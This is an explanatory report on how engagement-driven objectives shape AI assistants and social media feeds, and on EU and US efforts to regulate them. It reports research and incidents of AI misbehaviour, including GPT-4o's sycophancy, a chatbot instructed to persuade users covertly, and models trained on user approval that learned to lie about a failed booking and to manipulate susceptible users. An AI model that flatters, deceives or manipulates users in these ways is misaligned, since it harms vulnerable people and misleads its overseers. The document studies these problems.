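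The definition does not cover every loss of skill or independence. A traveller who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars is not disempowered, and neither is a patient who trusts a good doctor. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would disempower the user. Another Claude model rated each kind of potential from none to severe. In a check, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings.

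Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in personal conversations than in those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for both health and society, and under 1% for software development.

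Signs that the harm had occurred were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had done something that did not fit their values. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it. These percentages are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice don't always tell the assistant.

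Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Users can regret a message they sent, but they are unlikely to give a thumbs-down because of a false belief they still hold.

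Training an assistant on such ratings could therefore make it more disempowering. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations that invited disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. The preference model had not learned the users' tendency to rate disempowering answers more highly, but it would not have corrected an assistant that had.

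The study has no comparison group. Without Claude, someone who believes that the police are following him might have found people online to agree with him, and someone who wants a verdict on her boyfriend might have asked an equally blunt friend. Sharma and colleagues also saw only single conversations, not what happened to the people afterwards. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. They accept that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide. A defender of revealed preference would not object to that, but someone who wants systems to protect users' judgement would want to know whether people still approved a year later.

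### Covert and open persuasion

A company could also set out to change its users' minds. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for another eight weeks. In the covert group, they instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

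| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added app features that steered people towards economic topics. Lack of exposure only partly explains the small effect, because the estimate was still only 0.068 among people who did encounter the argument. A passing mention may also be a weak form of persuasion. The sentences about basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

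The covert group was more likely than the control group to find the chatbot biased and was about 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it, although both groups sent about the same number of messages during the study. A company that tried this would risk losing customers for a very small change in opinion.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect straight after the conversation. In an earlier test of the same chatbot, about attitudes to social media, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 over three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times that of covert persuasion.

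Open persuasion changed far more minds than hidden influence did, which is evidence against the view that hidden influence is the main danger. A rule requiring chatbots to disclose their aims would still permit open persuasion. It can also do good. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, so a chatbot might be able to talk Bob out of his new opinions. But Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. It moved supporters of basic income against it by 0.42 and opponents towards it by 0.22. Since the chatbot would argue either side, Klenk would probably call even the open conversation manipulative.

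Velez and colleagues tested one issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive ones. They also changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Their participants mostly used the chatbot for everyday tasks. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night about family, work and the news would give it many more chances to influence their views.

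## Whether companies can replace engagement as the objective

People were slightly less willing to keep using a chatbot that used covert persuasion in a study by Velez and colleagues, but more willing to return to one that flattered them in a study by Cheng and colleagues. A company that replaced engagement with another objective might therefore keep or lose users, depending on the new objective. Internal documents, staff accounts and companies' own publications describe several attempts to replace it.

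### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for wellbeing, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) found another motive in the company's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

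The company called its new objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a significant comment or a message 30, with multipliers that depended on whether the people were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Before multipliers, a post with 100 significant comments scored the same as one with 3,000 likes, whether the comments were congratulations or insults.

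Engineers built the first version in just over a month, according to an internal note quoted by CNN Business. CNN Business also reports that they surveyed tens of thousands of users and searched the company's data to decide how much a comment should count relative to a like. This gave them some evidence for the weights, but it could not show how publishers would respond to the new incentive. A Facebook spokeswoman denied that MSI was a "sea change", saying the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. If she was right, Facebook had mostly replaced one kind of engagement with another.

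Tests in August 2018 found that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg predicted, while the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly risen. In 2021, Stray and colleagues described MSI as an explicit proxy for wellbeing and said Facebook had published no outcomes for it. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 internal survey of 100,000 people, which compared users of the new ranking with a group that Facebook had kept on the old one for six months. It found no difference in general wellbeing.

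The survey could have missed a harm that reached both groups. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to make them. One of BuzzFeed's successes was a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race. A Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. When publishers and parties change what they post, people on the old ranking see the angrier posts too, so comparing the groups would understate the effect.

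BuzzFeed and the parties had an interest in complaining because the change affected their reach, but Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion. They found that misinformation and toxic or violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and proposed removing a boost for posts that the software predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook did this for political and health content in spring 2020. Staff then proposed going further. According to a memo about the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Two years after introducing MSI as a means to wellbeing, Facebook was rejecting improvements because they would lower MSI.

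### Quality signals and satisfaction surveys

YouTube changed its objective in stages. In 2012 it began to optimise for watch time as well as clicks. It later added predictions of how viewers would answer surveys about single videos. By 2023 it was also asking people about the whole homepage, for example whether it contained too much clickbait or too few new topics. Such questions can reveal problems that ratings of single videos miss, since a viewer may enjoy each of ten similar videos and still be tired of the subject.

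Many platforms also use quality signals, which are scores that don't depend on who is viewing the post. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice", and Facebook has used professional raters and measures of how trustworthy a website is. These scores often conflict with predicted engagement. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they dislike them.

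The platform staff whom Cunningham and colleagues brought together generally believed that giving weight to quality keeps more users in the long run. Several platforms had also found that predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention, though this depended on the wording of the question, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for it. In all these systems, the new signals supplement predicted engagement rather than replace it. Like Twitter, several platforms have found that users kept on roughly chronological feeds spend much less time on the platform and are less likely to stay. This is good evidence that removing predicted engagement altogether reduces use and retention, at least if nothing better than the time of posting takes its place.

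### Why a loss can become a gain

Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In three documented cases, the early result was the opposite of the later one.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
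| Facebook removes some quality signals for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sends some users fewer notifications | Use falls | Use higher after a year |

The first two cases come from Cunningham and colleagues. The third comes from Meta's data scientists, in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). They suspected that more satisfied people would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the experiment running for a year. Use slowly recovered and then rose above its old level.

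A likely explanation is that people react to a tempting headline immediately but learn only gradually whether an app is worth opening. Suppose a feed removes clickbait and visits immediately become 5% shorter. As users learn that their visits are more worthwhile, they come 1% more often each month. Total time on the app is 4% lower after one month, almost level after five and 7% higher after a year. A two-week test would show only the loss, and a company that relied on it would bring the clickbait back.

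These cases show that a better feed can keep its users. They don't show how often this happens, because companies have more reason to publicise changes that turned out to be profitable. The results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge were mixed even over several months, with time spent rising on X and falling on Facebook and Reddit. Long tests are also expensive, and a platform would need many large ones to find the weights that maximise retention, so in practice engineers can try only a few of the possible combinations.

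People may also use a platform more after a year without their wellbeing improving. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that changes to ranking usually move broad outcomes, such as wellbeing and polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general wellbeing did not change. One platform had concluded that "a narrow scope works". It could, for example, reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but found it very hard to make teenagers happier overall. A company that wants to replace engagement will therefore find it easier to measure specific bad experiences than overall wellbeing.

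### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o tested whether users would reward a better assistant. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that by April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure. Engineers were then preparing an update to GPT-4o, the default model. They made many versions and tried the few that scored best on intelligence and safety tests with a small number of users. The users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

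OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that HH's training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users than to its testers' unease.

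OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. Users immediately complained of flattery. One who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" got a reply saying the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

The company wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is probably only a partial explanation, because HH had also done better on daily return visits. Tracking whether people came back over a few days would not have exposed the flattery, and seems to have favoured it.

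Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the restored version, from March, was also too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in 2025 of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. Cases like these cannot establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. OpenAI could not have said either, because it was not searching conversations for signs of distress at the time.

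In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. They protested so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. In October the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

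OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) justified this by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models were warmer and let people adjust the warmth. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were already making their own replacements. The 0.1% figure understates how many people wanted the model, because users who didn't pay could not select it. Since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users in 2025, even 0.1% would be hundreds of thousands of people.

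A defender of revealed preference can treat the protests as strong evidence that GPT-4o was good for these users. But a relationship-seeking model can create some of the demand for itself, as Kirk and colleagues found in their month-long trial. People would object to losing the model whether it had been good for them or had become a bad habit, so the protests can't show which explanation is right. It would help to ask the same users six months later whether they were glad the model had gone. Most people in the 2018 experiment came to think giving up Facebook had been good for them.

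### Training on simulated users' approval

Some months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train on users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and rated each conversation. The researchers trained the assistant on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the retrained assistant.

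| Setting | What earned approval | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with faulty software | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the dangers |
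| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme opinions |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Not all real users would reward bad advice, so in the first setting the researchers made only some users susceptible. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise them from details about their character. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else sensible advice.

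Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while the other 98% approve only of honest advice. An assistant that is honest with everyone gets 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2%. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart can give each what it approves of and get 100%. A developer watching average approval would see a small improvement, from 98% to 100%, with no sign that the assistant had begun to harm the susceptible users.

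The usual precautions worked poorly. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up to three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but the assistant learned instead to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to identify the assistant that targeted 2% of users, since it scored about the same as before training.

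The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can produce a model that harms some users and not others, but not that it has done so in a commercial product. The researchers decided which simulated users would reward bad advice, and their descriptions of those users hinted that they were gullible or dependent. The model still targeted those users when the researchers left out the explicit hints. They also found harmful behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

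Later evidence from real users supports part of the argument. The GPT-4o update showed that thumbs-up data can contribute to flattery in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Sharma and colleagues then found that the share of thumbs-up ratings from Claude's users was higher in conversations that risked disempowering them. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent work which found that a long conversation alone can lead a model to give delusional replies, without further training. A developer that stopped training on users' ratings might therefore still have to watch for models that drift towards what a particular user wants to hear. None of this evidence concerns the most worrying result, the different treatment of susceptible users.

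### Stated aims and published results

After the rollback, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) stated that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". It added that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also said that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions and would help users think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of answering them.

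In the same statement, OpenAI says it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. HH is a counterexample, since people returned to it more often, yet the company withdrew it within days. The goal of 5% more daily users is compatible with the stated aims, because a more helpful assistant would also attract people. But a team can check its progress towards that goal every day, while the statement doesn't define a measure of whether people did what they came to do.

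OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. For this update, OpenAI created a test of emotional reliance, in which a language model checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. With teenagers, it also should not engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for people. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories of a test of its behavior with users under 18, including emotional reliance. OpenAI builds such tests from unusually difficult conversations, so the scores do not show how often problems occur in ordinary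 use.

OpenAI measures live conversations. After GPT-5's release, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures are useful for finding people who need help, but they don't measure whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. Checking each reply separately could also miss excessive use, because an assistant could give only acceptable replies to a man who talks to it until three every morning.

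OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have studied people's lives more directly. They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people as they used the chatbot daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but the MIT Media Lab cautions that such correlations do not establish cause.

Anthropic staff contributed to Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment, which, like OpenAI's live measurements, is limited to conversations. Mitchell and two of her co-authors work at Google. They argue that the whole field should measure long-term changes in users, but their proposal is not evidence of what Google optimises its own assistant for.

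### Following people for longer

Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who refers to depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may reflect curiosity about the subject, but one a week for ten weeks may be a sign of a worsening illness. Evaluators who test conversations one at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

Randomised trials can isolate the effect of an assistant, but they usually last only weeks, many participants drop out, and people may behave differently when they know researchers will read their conversations. Records of ordinary use cover longer periods and more natural behaviour, but researchers cannot use them to separate the effect of the assistant from that of a divorce or a new job, and companies own most of them. Researchers can use simulated users to study dangerous conversations without putting anyone at risk, but the simulations become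 less realistic as they get longer.

Companies could also estimate questionnaire scores from what people write to the assistant. This would give them a continuous measure without interrupting anyone. Mitchell and colleagues regard such estimates as weak approximations, because people may feel low without mentioning it and most of the questionnaires reflect Western ideas of mental health.

A convincing study would combine these methods. A company could randomly assign willing users to two versions of its assistant for a year, and ask about their mood, sleep and time with friends before, during and some months after the trial. It would also need to keep surveying people who stopped using the assistant. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 people in each group, by the sample-size formula given earlier. If 63% dropped out, as in the survey of Character.AI users,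 each group would have to start with about 17,000.

Even this study could miss the harm that Williams and colleagues found, because averages hide severe harm to a few people, as they do for feeds. If a new version lowered wellbeing by 0.6 standard deviations in only 2% of users, detecting the change in the average would take about 109,000 people per group. If researchers could identify the susceptible users beforehand, they would need only 44 per group, and could find them by screening about 2,200 people per group. Knowing who is likely to be at risk is therefore much more useful than surveying more people.

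Identifying them requires intimate information about people who may be unwell. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking participants to renew their consent during a long study, because they may later tell the assistant things they never expected to share when they first agreed. The company also has to agree to the study, because outside researchers can ask volunteers to donate their chat records but cannot randomly assign versions of ChatGPT to its existing users.

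## Whether law can change what these systems pursue

A government or a court might be able to make a company run a year-long trial or give up a profitable objective, which outside researchers can't do. In 2026 European regulators challenged how a large platform ranks its videos, and American juries found against platforms over the design of their apps. Legal measures differ in how directly they affect what a system optimises.

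| What the measure targets | Example | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking | Limits on using viewing time to choose videos | Changes it, if the limit is strict enough |
| Interface features | An off switch for autoplay | None, but the company has fewer ways to increase use |
| Access by age | No accounts for children under 15 | None for the users who remain |
| Harm already done | Damages and penalties | None directly, but some objectives become more expensive |

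### What the Digital Services Act requires

The *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, the companies that run these services must look for "systemic risks" arising from the services' design, including their algorithms. They must do this at least once a year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, to children and to people's physical and mental wellbeing.

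Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that their measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and that companies must consider how the measures affect rights such as freedom of expression.

Neither article prescribes an objective. A company may keep maximising viewing time if it deals adequately with the risks, and it first assesses those risks itself. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), Isola examines how TikTok assessed them in its 2025 report. TikTok acknowledged that seeing many similar videos can harm people even when each video follows its rules. But it gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also covered extended use and comparison with others. It rated the category's risk "Medium-High" before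 its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is meant to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. The report doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates. To support the lower rating, it cites removals of videos that broke the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok permits, so the number of removals doesn't show whether someone still sees five permitted videos about loneliness in a row.

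### The findings against TikTok

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties on the largest platforms. In February 2026 its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticised TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. The Commission thought TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and that parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls.

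The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. Breaks could help people even if the ranking stayed the same, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model they would give the user's deliberating side another chance to leave. But if TikTok still trained its recommender to maximise viewing time, training would favour videos that bring people back after the break.

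Findings in July dealt with the protection of minors, and a third set, on 6 November, concerned how TikTok's feed ranks videos. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This "rabbit hole effect" can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described the case as the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

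Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They focused on videos that were legal and followed TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they were concerned with repetition rather than any single video. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission keeps its specific tests secret so that platforms cannot tune their systems to pass them, a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law.

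The Commission asked TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The first two changes would make TikTok rely more on stated preferences and less on revealed ones.

How much would change depends on the numbers. Suppose a feed scores a video by the share of it a user will probably watch, plus *w* times a prediction of whether the user would ask for more like it, from −1 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). One user tends to watch sad videos to the end but would rather see fewer of them. For this user, the predictions for a sad video are 0.9 for the share watched and −0.5 for wanting more, and those for a cooking video are 0.6 and 0.3.

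| Weight on explicit preferences, *w* | Sad video | Cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A company could triple the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 and truthfully report that it had given explicit preferences more weight, but the sad video would stay on top unless the weight rose above 0.375. If the company dropped viewing time from the score, any positive weight would put the cooking video first. A regulator therefore has to look at what people are shown to know whether a change has worked. Isola similarly argues that the test under Article 35 should be whether users get fewer and shorter runs of harmful recommendations.

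Explicit preferences would not protect everyone. Few people use such controls, so engineers would have to rely on rough predictions for the rest. And a user with an eating disorder may ask for dieting videos, in which case the Commission's aims of following users' wishes and protecting their health would conflict.

Testing a safeguard can also harm the users who don't receive it. Martin describes the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who killed himself in 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review that Bloomberg obtained, he was in a control group, about 10% of users, that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Companies need control groups to learn whether a safeguard works. But withholding a safeguard that staff expect to prevent serious harm is much harder to justify than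 withholding a new layout, particularly when the group includes children.

A TikTok spokesperson called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The company called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it already gives people direct control over what they see. Both sets of findings are preliminary, so TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides.

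The Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings against X, in July 2024, to a €120 million fine in December 2025. At the same pace, it would decide the February case in the summer of 2027. The maximum fine is 6% of annual worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. If the X case is any guide, the actual fine would be far smaller, and an order to change the ranking could matter more to the company.

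### Europe's proposed rules for children

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, covers social networks, video platforms, games, app stores and AI chatbots. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would have to approve it before it became law.

The proposal would make some of the EU's existing recommendations binding. Guidelines from July 2025 discourage platforms from ranking minors' feeds by implicit signals, such as viewing time, unless this is in the child's best interests. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, notes that the guidelines instead favour survey answers and topics that users choose.

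Accounts of the proposed rule on ranking differ. Officials told Martin that it would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as requiring recommenders to drop implicit engagement signals for minors. Most large platforms could easily satisfy a ban on relying solely on engagement, since they already add survey predictions or quality scores, but dropping implicit signals would change recommenders' objective for every user under 18.

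Article 9 of the proposal would bar platforms from using designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). Examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks and rewards that users lose if they don't come back regularly. Because the rule covers designs that are "likely" to have this effect, a company could break it unintentionally, for example if training its system had produced the harmful behaviour.

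The age limits in the planned EU KIDS Act have attracted the most attention. Children under 13 would generally not be allowed their own accounts. Parents could open a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14, and teenagers could open their own from 15. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, the restricted accounts would allow at most one hour a day on each service, which parents could shorten but not extend. The limit wouldn't affect how the feed ranks posts during that hour, and children could still watch videos without an account on services that allow it.

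The age limit could still affect ranking indirectly. It applies only to services with certain risky features, including recommenders based on profiling, recommendations from outside the accounts a user follows, and designs that encourage heavy use. A company that removed every such feature could therefore admit younger teenagers. Dreyer points out that every large platform now has at least one. The large platforms would probably rather lose their youngest users than rebuild their whole service, but a smaller company might design a feed for these teenagers.

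Age checks affect adults as well. The design rules would apply unless a service had established that a user was over 18, so a 40-year-old who refused to prove their age would get the same protections as a teenager. Some adults might prefer those protections. But writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Schmon (2026) objects in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the proposal would put services behind age gates and undermine everyone's privacy. The objection applies less to ranking rules that cover all users, because a platform would not need to know anyone's age to follow them.

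### An off switch for adults

On 11 November the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace an existing directive on unfair commercial practices and would cover adults too. This proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements.

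The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and require companies to give people effective ways to turn off features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome a less conspicuous clause that treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law protects such decisions from unfair influence, and the clause makes clear that this protection covers someone deciding whether to watch another video, even though they pay nothing.

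The Commission estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. But Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.

Hardly anyone hid like counts until Meta made hiding them the default, which supports this objection. An off switch that most users never touch would protect few people. It would suit those who want to preserve users' own judgement, provided that the switch is easy to find and the feature stays off. It would also leave the ranking unchanged, so someone who turned off infinite scroll would see the same videos in the same order until the page ended.

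### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

American law has mostly dealt with harm after it happens. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. A ruling in June upheld the verdict. Stokel-Walker notes that TikTok had settled before the trial.

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The woman's lawyers therefore based their case on features the companies designed, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, rather than on particular videos. The companies' critics in Europe take a similar approach. Dreyer observes that the KIDS Act regulates design, which lets the EU avoid judging content, a task that has traditionally belonged to its member states.

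The companies disputed that their apps had caused her problems. A person's mental health depends on many things, including family and school. The experiments described earlier found small average effects, mostly in adults, which can't establish whether an app harmed one particular girl. Under California negligence law, a company's conduct has to be a substantial factor in the harm but not the only cause, and jurors decide this from the evidence about one person's life. This is a reasonable way to decide who should pay her, but the verdict is poor evidence about teenagers in general, because another jury could reach the opposite conclusion about someone else.

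European regulators avoid part of this problem because the Digital Services Act concerns foreseeable risks. The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess a risk properly or to take effective measures against it, not that TikTok harmed a named person.

Whether damages change a system's objective depends on their size and likelihood. A $567 million order against Meta in New Mexico is much larger than most awards to individuals, but it is roughly Meta's average daily revenue in 2025. The app described earlier would lose $73 million a year by adopting a feed that made its users happier. If keeping the old feed meant a 10% chance each year of having to pay $567 million, the expected cost would be about $57 million a year, and keeping it would still be more profitable. At 13%, the expected cost would be about $74 million, and switching would be slightly more profitable.

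A company might also respond to a verdict in ways that do little for users, such as adding warnings, settling claims quietly or doing less research that could appear in court. Doing less research would be particularly harmful, because much of what outsiders know about Facebook's ranking came from its internal studies.

A settlement can require specific changes. On 26 August 2026 Meta settled a case over claims that it had designed features to foster addictive behaviour in teenagers and misled the public about safety (Mackiewicz, 2026, *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the 'Social Reckoning'*). Stonelake (2026), a former Meta director who has sued the company, argues in *Meta's Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law* that this court-enforced agreement proves its requirements are feasible. Other settlements have done less to change ranking. Commission officials told Martin that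 TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama "does not go as deep" into its recommender as their own case.

### Is a ranking speech?

Stonelake also thinks courts would find a law imposing the same requirements broadly unconstitutional. Unlike a settlement, a law binds companies that have not agreed to its terms. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to regulate speech, and platforms argue that choosing and ordering posts is a form of speech, like editing a newspaper.

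The Supreme Court partly agreed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The majority treated a feed as expressive when the platform applies its own standards to decide which posts to include or favour. It left open whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour is also expressive.

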